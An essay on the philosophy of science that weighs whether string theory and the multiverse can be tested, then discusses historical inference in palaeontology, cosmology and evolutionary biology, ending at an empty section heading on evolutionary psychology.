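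The multiverse is a collection of regions far beyond the part of the universe we can see, where conditions or even the local laws of physics are different. Cosmologists arrived at it through inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe. In many versions, inflation never stops everywhere at once but ends in separate bubbles. If string theory is right, different bubbles could contain different solutions from the landscape. But as Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019) point out in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*, physicists have not worked out how inflation would arise from string theory. Some string theorists also suspect that most of the 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions are inconsistent with gravity, which might rule out a multiverse of this kind.

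### Pursuing, believing and accepting

Larry Laudan, the critic of Popper's dividing line, also distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* that scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, while scientists who pursue one only work on it, and may think it less credible than its rivals. If scientists pursued only the best-supported theories, no new theory could gather support. When John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, it had serious problems, and the established theory of chemical attraction had a century of successes. But Dalton's theory gave chemists the task of working out the relative weights of atoms from the proportions in which elements combine.

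Belief in a theory comes in degrees. A physicist could reasonably work on string theory whether they gave it a 5 per cent or an 80 per cent chance of being true.

Physicists are willing to work on untested theories but are much stricter about accepting them. They count the Higgs boson among the established facts of physics, but not strings. The serious disagreement is over whether to believe untested theories, and whether confident belief without tests will lead physicists to relax their standards for acceptance. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* also applies Laudan's distinction to the dispute over string theory.

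### The case against support without tests

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, start from Popper's premise that a scientific theory must be falsifiable. They say that some string theorists and cosmologists want to exempt their theories from testing because the theories are elegant or have no rivals. They argue that elegance is a poor guide, since it also counted in favour of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices, and the SU(5) theory, which proton-decay experiments refuted in its simplest form. They also warn that if physicists claim a good enough theory needs no data, pseudoscientists can claim the same, at a time when politicians already question climate science and evolution. Ellis and Silk conclude that only testable theories should be called science, and that journals could move speculative work into categories such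 as mathematical cosmology.

Woit supported the article *Defend the Integrity of Physics* in a blog post of the same title, where he complained that prominent theorists would not admit that a cherished idea had failed. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has called "post-empirical science" an oxymoron.

The first premise is the weakest, because the falsifiability criterion fails to separate science from non-science even in easier cases. The argument from history doesn't depend on that premise. It holds that elegant theories often turn out wrong, so physicists should not be confident of one before testing it. But a list of failures doesn't show how often such confidence is misplaced. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, Rovelli (2016), a critic of string theory, gives examples of confidence that proved justified. Kepler trusted Copernicus's system before it predicted better than Ptolemy's,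 and Einstein trusted general relativity before the 1919 eclipse.

Ellis and Silk end by asking theorists what possible evidence would make them give up their theory. It's a good question even for someone who rejects Ellis and Silk's definition of science.

### Carroll's defence of the multiverse

The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that falsifiability is a clumsy stand-in for two better requirements. A theory should be definite, meaning that it makes a specific claim about the world that is not compatible with every conceivable fact. It should also be empirical, meaning that physicists judge it by how well it accounts for what they observe. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, argues that the multiverse can meet both, although nobody can observe the other regions. He distinguishes five levels of falsifiability:

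| Level | Tests that could count against the theory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None that anyone can imagine | Freud, Adler and Marx, as Popper saw them |
| 2 | Imaginable, but impossible for us to carry out | The multiverse in general |
| 3 | Physically possible, but hopelessly impractical | Anything that needs a collider the size of the galaxy |
| 4 | Practical, but covering only some versions of the theory | Dark energy that changes very slowly |
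| 5 | Practical and decisive | General relativity |

Carroll puts the important boundary between levels 1 and 2, because a theory at any level from 2 to 5 might be true. Some multiverse models reach level 4. If bubbles formed often enough, another one should have collided with ours and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation remaining from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to set an upper limit on how often bubbles can form. Carroll thinks it would be odd to call the same idea scientific if bubbles form often and unscientific if they form rarely.

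His main example of indirect evidence is the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space. Rough estimates from quantum theory are about 10¹²⁰ times too large. In 1987 Steven Weinberg reasoned that if the constant varies across a multiverse, observers will find themselves only where it is small enough for galaxies to form. Nothing in this argument requires the constant to be very much smaller than that, so astronomers should expect a value above zero and not far below the upper limits known at the time. Many physicists expected an undiscovered mechanism to make it exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and a small positive constant is the simplest explanation.

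Suppose that before 1998 a physicist gave a 60 per cent chance to a mechanism that makes the cosmological constant exactly zero, 30 per cent to one that makes it small but not zero, and 10 per cent to the multiverse. The discovery that the constant is not zero rules out the first. If the observed value had a 20 per cent chance under the second and a 50 per cent chance in a multiverse, the probability of the multiverse rises from 10 to about 45 per cent. If the value instead had a 5 per cent chance in a multiverse, and the other figures stayed the same, that probability falls to about 8 per cent.

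To choose between 50 and 5, physicists need a rule for how common each value is among infinitely many regions, and they have not agreed on one. Carroll calls this the measure problem. In response, he points out that quantum mechanics also needs a rule for assigning probabilities. Physicists can check that rule in the laboratory, but he finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would test such a rule for the multiverse.

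Ellis and Silk go too far when they object that the multiverse could explain any measured value of the cosmological constant. By Weinberg's reasoning, a value thousands of times smaller than galaxies require would have been surprising. But theorists have no agreed rule, which leaves them a lot of room to adjust their expectations after the measurement. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes doubt that reasoning like Weinberg's has produced any real empirical prediction so far.

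Carroll's strongest point is that a physicist deciding whether to look for a formula that fixes the constant's value can't ignore the multiverse, because nobody will find one if the constant varies from place to place. This justifies taking the multiverse seriously but not accepting it, and Carroll acknowledges that physicists a century from now may still put its probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

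### Dawid's arguments for an untested theory

The philosopher Richard Dawid goes further than Carroll, arguing in his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* and later work that physicists can have good reason to think an untested theory is probably right. He starts from the same problem as Salmon, that untested rivals could fit all the data that support a well-tested theory. In his 2026 restatement, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, he argues that physicists trust general relativity's next prediction because they think no such rivals remain to be discovered. Evidence about whether undiscovered rivals exist can therefore support a theory, even if it comes from the history of research instead of an experiment.

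Dawid finds three kinds of evidence. The first is that physicists have searched hard for an alternative and failed. The second is successful predictions that nobody planned for. If many rival theories had been possible, the physicists who built general relativity would have been very lucky to pick the one whose predictions came true. String theory has no such successes, so Dawid's third kind of evidence comes from related theories. As *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) sets out the argument, a theory gains support if earlier theories in the same tradition, chosen for similar reasons, went on to pass their tests. Particle physicists, for example, were confident that the Higgs boson existed long before they found it in 2012.

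The third kind is an unexpected explanatory link, where a theory built to explain one thing turns out to explain another. Physicists first developed string theory in the late 1960s to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Some later noticed that its equations contained a particle with the properties a carrier of gravity should have.

Physicists may fail to find a rival to string theory only because the problem is hard. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that string theory has no viable rival. If no rival exists, the search is bound to fail. If rivals exist but physicists had a 50 per cent chance of missing them, the failed search raises the physicist's estimate from 20 per cent to 33. If they had a 95 per cent chance of missing them, the estimate rises only to 21. This is why Dawid wants his arguments to work together, and *Cosmological Inflation and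 Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) explains that he requires at least two of them. A record of success in the same field is some evidence that physicists there are good at finding the theories that exist. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) is Dawid's attempt to show why these arguments deserve more weight than other reasons for trusting a theory.

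Menon, another philosopher, objects that the support may be real but negligible, as in the second calculation. Ellis and Silk add that physicists may be looking for a theory that doesn't exist, since gravity might not have to be unified with the other forces. In that case, a lack of rivals would not support string theory at all.

Rovelli objects that "no alternative" always means no alternative under certain assumptions. He works on loop quantum gravity, a rival approach, and observes that its supporters also think it is the only option, because they start from different assumptions. *No alternative to proliferation* therefore recommends that physicists deliberately try to build rival theories. This would also strengthen Dawid's first argument, since a failed search for alternatives is weak evidence if few people took part.

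Nowry (2024) tests Dawid's arguments on a theory that failed. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and Nowry argues that Dawid's reasoning would have supported Henri Poincaré's version of this theory just as well. Dawid's arguments are meant only to show that a theory is probable, so one failure can't refute them. But his second argument relies on a track record, so he needs to count failures as well as successes like the Higgs boson.

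Part of the dispute is over the word "confirm". Philosophers who use Bayes' rule say that evidence "confirms" a theory if it makes the theory even slightly more probable, while most physicists use "confirmed" to mean established. Rovelli accuses Dawid of doing too little to clear this up, and says that some string theorists were delighted to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation. He writes that nobody sensible would entrust their life to a prediction of string theory, though we entrust our lives to Newton's mechanics all the time. 4gravitons' *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?* (2016), a post on a physics blog, accepts that scientists use non-empirical reasoning but objects to Dawid's examples, arguing that string theory doesn't need this kind of support and the multiverse hasn't yet earned it.

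In his restatement, Dawid says explicitly that these arguments alone cannot give a theory the standing of one that has passed many tests, which removes most of his disagreement with Rovelli about acceptance. He still claims that the arguments can make a theory fairly probable, and that calling string theory mere speculation is a serious mistake. He also reports that string theorists have become more cautious in public since the 1990s, and now tend to defend their work as worth pursuing rather than likely to be right. One reason is that decades of effort have not produced a complete theory, a problem Woit takes up in *The Chronic Incompleteness of String Theory*.

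Dawid also maintains that the arguments for string theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago, which is hard to reconcile with Rovelli's list of failures. According to Rovelli, string theorists predicted a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at CERN, and new particles at energies its collider could reach. Experiments have supported none of these predictions. Rovelli accepts that the theory is flexible enough to survive these failures, but says that by Bayesian standards the missing particles alone dramatically lower its probability.

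How much the failure to find the particles counts against string theory depends on how strongly the theory implied that they would appear. Suppose physicists had a 5 per cent chance of finding them if string theory is false. If the theory made the discovery 80 per cent likely, failing to find them multiplies the odds on string theory by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If it made the discovery only 10 per cent likely, the odds barely change. String theorists may now prefer the 10 per cent figure, but anyone who held it beforehand should also have regarded a discovery as weak evidence for the theory, because it would only have doubled the odds. With the 80 per cent figure, a discovery would have multiplied them by 16.

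### A particle family missing from string models

In *How to Falsify String Theory at a Collider*, Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues (2024) looked for something that no known string model can produce, rather than something string theory predicts.

The weak nuclear force groups particles into families, such as the pair formed by the electron and its neutrino. In the simplest string models, matter particles are strings with two loose ends, and each end can carry one label belonging to a force. Two weak-force labels allow families of up to three particles, but a family of five, or "5-plet", would need four labels. More elaborate models allow larger families, but every known example also includes lighter or similarly heavy particles in smaller families. Baumgart and colleagues therefore propose that finding a 5-plet without these other particles would rule out all known string models.

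Such a particle should leave a recognisable track. Its charged members would be slightly heavier than the neutral one and would quickly decay into it. The last charged member would travel a couple of centimetres on average before turning into a neutral particle that detectors can't see, so its track would seem to stop abruptly. The ATLAS team had already searched for vanishing tracks for another reason and found three events, the number they expected from known processes. Baumgart and colleagues calculated from this that a lone 5-plet must be heavier than about 675 GeV, and they expect the upgraded collider to raise that limit to about 800 GeV at best. The 5-plet would be a good dark matter candidate at 14,000 GeV, but the collider has far too little energy to make a pair that heavy.

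This gives string theorists an answer to Ellis and Silk's question about what would change their minds. But the search can only count against string theory. The Standard Model and most of the alternatives that physicists take seriously have no 5-plet either. If string theory gives a 100 per cent chance of finding nothing and its rivals give 99 per cent, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 1.01. By Mayo's standard, an empty search is hardly a test of string theory. Hicks told Penn Today that the team was "stress-testing" string theory to see if it holds up, but years of empty searches would be no reason to believe the theory.

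Even the discovery of a lone 5-plet might not be decisive. Baumgart and colleagues admit that theorists can build "contrived" models with large families, and that they themselves have no proof that string theory excludes a lone 5-plet. They infer that it does from the models built so far. A discovery would therefore contradict string theory combined with the assumption that nobody has overlooked a way to produce a lone 5-plet. String theorists could give up the assumption, as Le Verrier gave up the assumption that there was no planet beyond Uranus. Jonathan Heckman, one of the physicists behind the proposal, told Penn Today that string theory would be "in enormous trouble", which seems about right. A proof that no version of string theory allows a lone 5-plet would be more valuable than another search, because it would make the theory falsifiable in Popper's strict sense on this point.

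### Black holes that the collider did not make

Some string-inspired models are much easier to test. In one group of models, gravity is about as strong as the other forces but seems weak because it spreads into extra dimensions far larger than string theorists usually suppose. The energy at which gravity becomes strong could then be a few thousand GeV instead of 10¹⁸ GeV, and colliding protons might form microscopic black holes. These would evaporate at once in a spray of energetic particles. At slightly lower masses, the collisions might produce "string balls", which are long, tangled, highly excited strings.

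The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, looked for these sprays in collisions from 2016 to 2018 and found no more than the Standard Model predicts. It excluded black holes lighter than 8,400 to 11,400 GeV and string balls lighter than 9,000 to 10,700 GeV, depending on the model, at 95 per cent confidence. These limits depend on auxiliary assumptions. One limit was about 1,400 GeV higher than before, and 60 per cent of the increase came from better knowledge of how a proton's momentum is divided among its parts.

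The models in that range made a prediction that failed, and physicists have good reason to reject them. But the search did not rule out every version. For example, if gravity becomes strong at 6,000 GeV and the lightest black hole has a mass of 11,000 GeV, the collider would have made too few black holes for CMS to exclude that version in any of the models it tested. String theory as a whole is much harder to refute this way, because it doesn't require large extra dimensions. The extra dimensions could be as small as the strings themselves, in which case the collider would never make a black hole. In Lakatos's terms, the CMS physicists refuted part of the theory's protective belt but did not test its core.

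Theorists who proposed large extra dimensions made a risky prediction. If the CMS experiment had found string balls, the discovery would have been very strong support for string theory, since hardly anyone would have expected them without it. The failure to find them is only weak evidence against the theory, because few string theorists thought the dimensions were likely to be large enough to produce them.

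### Supersymmetry and naturalness

More physicists expected the collider to find supersymmetry. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between the two basic classes of particles, one of which includes electrons and the other photons, and it gives every known particle an undiscovered partner. If the symmetry were exact, the partners would have the same masses as the known particles, and physicists would have found them long ago. Any partners must be heavier, but supersymmetry alone doesn't fix how much heavier. String theorists also generally expect partners to exist at some energy.

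Physicists expected the collider to find supersymmetry's partner particles because of a further assumption, called naturalness. Quantum effects from very heavy particles should push the mass of the Higgs boson far above its measured value unless something cancels them almost perfectly. The partners would do this automatically, but only if they were not much heavier than the Higgs boson, which would put them within the collider's reach.

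King reports that ATLAS has excluded partners of the top quark up to about 1,000 GeV and certain partners of the force-carrying particles up to about 850 GeV. The unwanted effects that must cancel grow roughly with the square of the partners' masses, so doubling the lower limit on those masses makes the required cancellation about four times as delicate. No single result settled the matter, because physicists had not agreed how delicate a cancellation must be to count as unnatural. They can respond by giving up either supersymmetry or naturalness, and many have come to doubt naturalness.

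The usual measure of delicacy also depends partly on which of a theory's numbers a physicist treats as basic. It is the percentage change in a predicted quantity for each 1 per cent change in one of those basic numbers. If the prediction is proportional to x², the measure is about 2 when x is treated as basic and 1 when x² is. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, concludes that such figures can't be objective measures of how plausible a theory is.

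Hossenfelder regards naturalness as an aesthetic preference. Profumo replies that the word covers several ideas, and that this criticism applies mainly to those about numbers. The philosopher Porter Williams defends another of these ideas, that physics at everyday energies should not depend on the details of physics at very high ones. This holds almost everywhere else in particle physics, so if it fails for the Higgs boson, physicists have learnt something surprising from the collider even though they found no new particles.

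Supersymmetry with heavier partner particles remains possible, and the upgraded collider should extend the search beyond 1,500 GeV. But physicists have changed what they work on without waiting for a refutation. King describes a shift towards complicated, narrow and even ad hoc models that theorists would once have thought too ugly to bother with. Physicists pursue these models because the ideas are radically new or because existing experiments can test them soon.

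## How claims about the past are tested

Physicists can't test string theory directly because their colliders are far too weak. Palaeontologists study events that are already over, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, and can't repeat them under controlled conditions. In 2000 Henry Gee, an editor of the journal *Nature*, concluded that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because no experiment can test them.

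The biologist Sonleitner had already answered this argument in *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?* (1986). Others must be able to repeat the observations, but the event itself need not happen again. A geologist can return to the same layer of rock, and a sceptic can re-examine the same fossil. A claim about a single past event is testable if it implies something about what observers should find now.

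### Rival explanations and their traces

In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Cleland (2002) compared how the two kinds of scientist work. Experimenters create a condition, check whether the predicted effect follows, and then vary other conditions that might have made the prediction succeed or fail. Historical scientists start with puzzling traces, propose several incompatible explanations, and look for a "smoking gun", Cleland's term for a further trace that only one of the explanations gives them reason to expect.

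In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, while most geologists thought that the Earth's crust moves only up and down. Oceanographers later found stripes of alternating magnetism in the sea floor, arranged symmetrically on either side of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. The stripes make sense if new crust forms at the ridge and spreads outwards, but there would be no reason to expect them if the crust moved only up and down.

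A smoking gun shows only that one explanation is better than the others people have thought of, and the right explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

Experiments don't always settle a question either. In 1976 the Viking landers added a radioactive nutrient solution to Martian soil, which gave off gas as if microbes were feeding on the nutrients. Soil that had first been heated to 160°C did not react. But a second dose of nutrients unexpectedly produced no new burst of gas, and the landers could not run the further experiments that scientists then wanted. Most scientists now think that chemistry alone produced the gas, though two of the original investigators continued to insist that they had found life.

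Cleland is optimistic about historical science because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many separate traces, and a few of them are enough to show that it happened. When a ball breaks a window, for example, a few pieces of glass are enough to show that the window broke. But a single cause rarely guarantees its effects. A short circuit burns a house down only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out. Because of this asymmetry, it is easier to prevent a crime than to remove every trace of it afterwards.

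Lewis described the traces as sufficient, given the laws of nature, to establish the event. Cleland allows that they may only make it very probable. In either version, the asymmetry implies that traces exist, but not that anyone can find or understand them.

### The extinction of the dinosaurs

In many parts of the world, a thin layer of clay lies between rocks from the Cretaceous period, the last age of the dinosaurs, and the rocks above them. *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (Cleland, 2011) describes how scientists used this layer to explain the extinction at the end of that period. Before 1980, palaeontologists seriously considered explanations including disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby exploding star and a meteorite. Most of them suspected they would never know which was right.

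The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to find out how long the clay had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that reaches the Earth in meteoritic dust at a roughly constant rate. The longer the clay had taken to form, the more iridium it should contain. The results they published in 1980 showed far more iridium than a steady fall of dust could explain. The clay contained about 30 times as much as the limestone on either side, and tests elsewhere in the world found a similar excess.

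Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the centre while the planet was forming. Many asteroids and comets contain much more, and so does the Earth's mantle, which supplies material to volcanoes. Enormous eruptions took place in India at around the time of the extinction, so there were two main explanations for the iridium, an impact and volcanic activity.

The meteorite hypothesis did not strictly contradict the other explanations for the dinosaurs' extinction. A disease could have killed them shortly before the meteorite hit. But researchers stopped discussing disease because there was now independent evidence of an impact that could have killed the dinosaurs, and no such evidence of an epidemic.

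In 1984 geologists reported that the clay also contained quartz grains with crossed sets of parallel fractures, which form only under very high pressure. At the time, scientists knew of such grains only at meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Later fieldwork did not support the suggestion that violent eruptions could also produce them. The quartz was therefore the trace that distinguished a meteorite impact from volcanic eruptions, and together with the iridium it convinced most geologists that a meteorite 10 to 15 km wide had hit the Earth.

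They then looked for a crater. In the early 1990s they identified one at Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. It is roughly 200 km across and lies under a kilometre of younger rock, but it shows up in gravity measurements. Cleland argues that the crater was not decisive. Most of the Earth's surface is ocean, and the sea floor gradually sinks back into the mantle, so geologists would not have been surprised to find no crater. A failed search would therefore have been weak evidence against the impact, but the successful search was still important, since craters of that size are extremely rare and this one was about the right age.

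Palaeontologists still had to show that the impact caused the extinction, which meant showing that the extinction was sudden and worldwide. Peter Ward studied ammonites, extinct relatives of squid that had coiled shells. On the Spanish coast, the highest ammonite he could find was 10 metres below the clay, which suggested that they had died out thousands of years before the impact. He later found plenty of them right up to the clay a short distance away in France. Other researchers found abundant pollen from flowering plants just below the clay and abundant fern spores just above it. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated land, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted in 1980.

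Ward described his work as testing a prediction. Cleland thinks the prediction was too vague to deserve the name, because it amounted to saying that some rocks somewhere probably contain ammonites just below the clay. But a vague prediction can still provide a good test if it succeeds. Ammonites right up to the clay would be very surprising if they had died out thousands of years earlier. Failing to find them at one site is weak evidence, because it could easily happen either way. (In Meehl's large directional tests, by contrast, failures are strong evidence and successes are weak.)

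Historical scientists can reasonably ignore one failure to find predicted fossils, but repeated failures would have counted against the claim that ammonites lived until the impact. Suppose that, if the claim is true, a good site has a 30 per cent chance of showing it. The chance that one site fails to show it is then 70 per cent, but the chance that ten independent sites all fail is only about 3 per cent.

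### Searching for Tiktaalik

Other philosophers give predictions a larger role than Cleland does. Turner (2013) accepts that much historical research fits Cleland's description, but denies that all of it does. The discovery of *Tiktaalik* supports this view, because palaeontologists worked out in advance what kind of rock to search.

If four-limbed land animals evolved from fish, some animals should have had features of both. Fossils known in the 1990s included fish with sturdy, bony fins from about 380 million years ago and four-limbed animals from about 365 million years ago. Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and their colleagues therefore looked for exposed rocks between those ages that had formed in shallow streams, where such an animal might have lived. They used geological maps to find such rocks on Ellesmere Island in Arctic Canada.

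Paleontologists began searching the Canadian Arctic in 1999, and in 2004 they found several specimens of *Tiktaalik* in rocks about 375 million years old. It had scales, gills and fins like a fish, but it also had a flat head, a neck that let the head move separately from the shoulders, and fin bones that correspond to an upper arm, a forearm and part of a wrist.

Anyone who thought that fish and land animals had separate origins had no particular reason to expect this combination. Still, the team may have been partly lucky in its reasoning about dates. In 2010, researchers in Poland reported footprints, apparently from four-limbed animals, that were more than 15 million years older than *Tiktaalik*. Some palaeontologists doubt that animals with limbs made them. If they did, *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of an intermediate group rather than an ancestor of the first four-limbed animals,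 and the team had relied on a false assumption about when limbs first appeared. The find would still be evidence that intermediate animals existed, but not that they first evolved in the period the team searched.

### The cosmic microwave background

Physicists make the same kind of inference when they study the early universe. In the early 1960s they had two main theories of the universe's history. According to the big bang theory, it was once extremely hot and dense. According to the steady state theory, it has always looked much as it does now, with new matter forming to fill the gaps as it expands.

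Robert Dicke and his colleagues at Princeton worked out that a hot early universe should have left a faint glow of microwaves coming equally from every direction, with a temperature a few degrees above absolute zero. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had made a similar prediction in 1948, but few people remembered it. At around the same time as the Princeton work, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories were trying to get rid of a constant hiss in a sensitive antenna built for satellite communication. The hiss remained after they cleaned out pigeon droppings, and it was equally strong wherever they pointed the antenna. It matched a temperature of about three degrees above absolute zero. In 1965 they heard about the Princeton work and learnt that they had found the predicted glow.

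The steady state theory did not predict this radiation. Some of its supporters suggested that dust had absorbed starlight and re-emitted it as microwaves. But in 1990 the COBE satellite showed that the radiation's mixture of wavelengths is almost exactly what a body at a single temperature would emit. This is expected if the radiation came from a hot, uniform early universe, but it would be hard to produce by combining the light of stars at many different distances.

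Penzias and Wilson found the radiation by accident, as the Alvarezes found the iridium, but other physicists had already predicted the radiation. Cleland judges rival hypotheses by how well they explain a trace, whether or not anyone predicted it. This is mostly right, but an early prediction rules out the suspicion that theorists adjusted their theory to fit the result.

### How much information survives

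The philosopher Elliott Sober is less optimistic than Cleland about how much of the past scientists can recover. He compares some natural processes to a ball dropped from the rim of a bowl. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released, so no one can tell from its final position where it started.

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, make this idea precise for systems that change at random between a fixed set of states. They measure how much, on average, one can learn about a system's past state by observing its present one. This quantity shrinks exponentially towards zero as time passes, provided that:

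- the chances of moving between states stay the same
- the system can eventually get from any state to any other
- it can also remain where it is
- its next state depends only on its current one.

Suppose, for example, that a species either has a trait or lacks it, and has a 1 per cent chance of switching in each million years. If the species has the trait now, the likelihood ratio for its having had the trait n million years ago is

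(1 + 0.98ⁿ) / (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

After 10 million years the ratio is about 10, so the present trait is good evidence. After 100 million years the ratio is 1.3, and after 300 million it is 1.005, so the trait is practically worthless as evidence.

Biologists can partly make up for this by studying many descendants. If the ancestral species split immediately into 100 lineages that evolved independently for 100 million years, about 57 should still have the trait if the ancestor had it. Finding 57 with the trait and 43 without would give a likelihood ratio of about 42, although each species alone provides almost no evidence. Real species share much of their history, so they usually provide less information.

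How a trait spread also matters. Suppose that every member of a population now has it, and a biologist wants to know whether 50 individuals or only 5 had it long ago. In the model that Sober and Steel use, with no new mutations and unlimited time, the likelihood ratio is 50/5, or 10, if the trait spread by chance. If natural selection favoured the trait, the ratio is

(1 − c⁵⁰) / (1 − c⁵),

where c is the fitness of individuals without the trait divided by the fitness of those with it. For c = 0.9, this is only about 2.4. A useful trait would probably have taken over from either starting point, so its success is weak evidence about where it started. If the trait was harmful by a similar amount, so that c = 1/0.9, the ratio is about 280.

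Darwin argued that arbitrary similarities are better evidence of a common ancestor than useful ones. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins are so useful for swimming that unrelated animals could easily evolve them separately. One arbitrary similarity is that all known life builds its proteins from the same 20 or so amino acids, though more than a hundred exist and biochemists have made working proteins from other sets.

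Scientists have inferred the colours of some dinosaurs from fossils, which the philosopher Derek Turner had argued they would probably never be able to do. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues reported that a fossil feather still contained melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment. The shape of melanosomes is related to colour in living birds, and by 2010 researchers had used them to work out that *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, probably had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Vinther recalled in The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* that everyone thought he was going off on a whim when he first suggested looking for melanosomes.

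Cleland takes this as evidence that natural processes often degrade information without destroying it, and that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, admits that his prediction failed but denies that one success shows that most lost information is recoverable. He seems right, because the possibility of finding a trace is no reason to expect one. Feathers may also be a favourable case, since the melanosomes in reptile skin may not vary enough in shape to reveal its colour. Scientists have to investigate how much has survived for each kind of trace. Some have heated feathers under pressure, for instance, to see what fossilisation does to melanosomes.

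Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, so in this case the evidence was available long before anyone thought to look for it. Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, argues that debates about historical science have focused too much on the information lost over geological time and too little on how scientists produce, store and manage their data.

### Popper and Darwinism

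Popper doubted that natural selection could be tested, though he is often quoted as saying this about evolution as a whole. He accepted that living species descend from common ancestors. In his 1974 autobiography, he called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework that can guide scientists towards testable theories without being testable itself. He meant this partly as praise, since he thought natural selection had been extremely useful to biologists.

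*Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) sets out Popper's reasons for doubting that natural selection could be tested. Popper imagined explorers finding only three species of bacteria on Mars. Supporters of natural selection could say that only these three had been well enough adapted to survive, even though the theory might seem to predict a great variety of life. The theory did predict gradual evolution, but so did several of its rivals. Popper also complained that biologists tended to judge how well adapted a species was by whether it survived. If "adapted" just means "surviving", adaptation can't explain why a species survived.

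Popper wrote in *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind* (1978) that he had been wrong about the testability and logical status of natural selection, though he still thought it was difficult to test severely. One of his examples was the spread of dark moths where soot had blackened the trees. He now thought that biologists could state the theory in a testable form, but that in this form it had exceptions. The main exception was sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates, even if it makes survival harder.

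It is debatable how much Popper changed his mind. Elgin and Sober (2017), in *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory*, argue that he kept the substance of his original claim that evolutionary theory contains no testable laws. Dolbeault also thinks the apparent change depended on defining natural selection more narrowly, so that it excludes sexual selection. Under that definition, the claim that natural selection explains all of evolution is testable but false. Biologists normally include sexual selection, and Dolbeault argues that Popper still considered this broader theory hardly testable.

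The disagreement matters less for particular cases. A biologist who says that dark moths spread because birds ate the pale ones, which stood out on sooty trees, does not need a law that covers all of evolution. If the explanation is right, dark moths should have become rarer when the air got cleaner, and they did. Popper himself wrote in 1957 that historical sciences mostly take general laws for granted and use them to test claims about particular events.

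In 1980 Popper wrote to *New Scientist*, in reply to an article by the palaeontologist Beverly Halstead, to correct the impression that he considered palaeontology and the history of life unscientific. He insisted that "their hypotheses can in many cases be tested". A year later, the creationist Duane Gish still cited him as an authority for the claim that evolution is not a scientific theory. Sonleitner observed that Gish and other creationists also kept presenting evidence that they said refuted evolution, although an untestable theory could not be refuted. Brush wrote in *Popper and Evolution* that opponents of evolution were still using Popper's philosophy a decade later.

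### When historical inference works

The extinction of the dinosaurs was a good subject for historical inference because the impact spread quartz and iridium around the world, and both last for tens of millions of years. Scientists have found it harder to explain the even larger extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, partly because few good exposures of rock survive from that time.

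Durable traces can't settle a question if the rival explanations lead scientists to expect the same ones. In 1996 researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported possible signs of ancient life in a Martian meteorite called ALH84001. The meteorite contained tiny, very pure magnetic crystals like those that some bacteria make on Earth. Cleland reports that nobody then knew of a nonliving process that could make such crystals, but that most scientists were unconvinced because nobody had ruled one out. The crystals had survived, but scientists didn't know enough about what chemistry could do without life to tell whether living things had made them.

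They were in a better position with the quartz because they could examine known craters, nuclear test sites and volcanoes to see which had produced the same fractures. Similarly, Vinther could compare fossil melanosomes with those of living birds. Historical scientists can't repeat a past event, but they can often study how such events leave traces.

Rival hypotheses also need to be definite. According to the "snowball Earth" hypothesis, ice covered the whole planet several times more than 500 million years ago. Some geologists expected such a freeze to stop sediment from forming, but in 2002 a team working in Oman found sediment layers from one of these periods. Supporters of the hypothesis had never agreed on whether the oceans froze completely or how long each freeze lasted, so the layers counted against the most extreme version but not against milder ones.

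A conclusion is much safer when several independent kinds of trace support it. If geologists had been wrong about the iridium, they would still have had the quartz, tiny glass droplets from molten rock, and the crater. Hypotheses about extinct animals' behaviour seldom have this much support, because bones and shells fossilise far more often than anything that records what an animal did, let alone what went on in its mind.

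## What an evolutionary psychology hypothesis asserts, and whether it can be tested

Because ancient minds left few traces, evolutionary psychologists mostly study living people, using surveys, experiments and comparisons between cultures. Even good evidence about how the mind works may leave its evolutionary explanation in doubt.

### A claim about the present and a claim about the past

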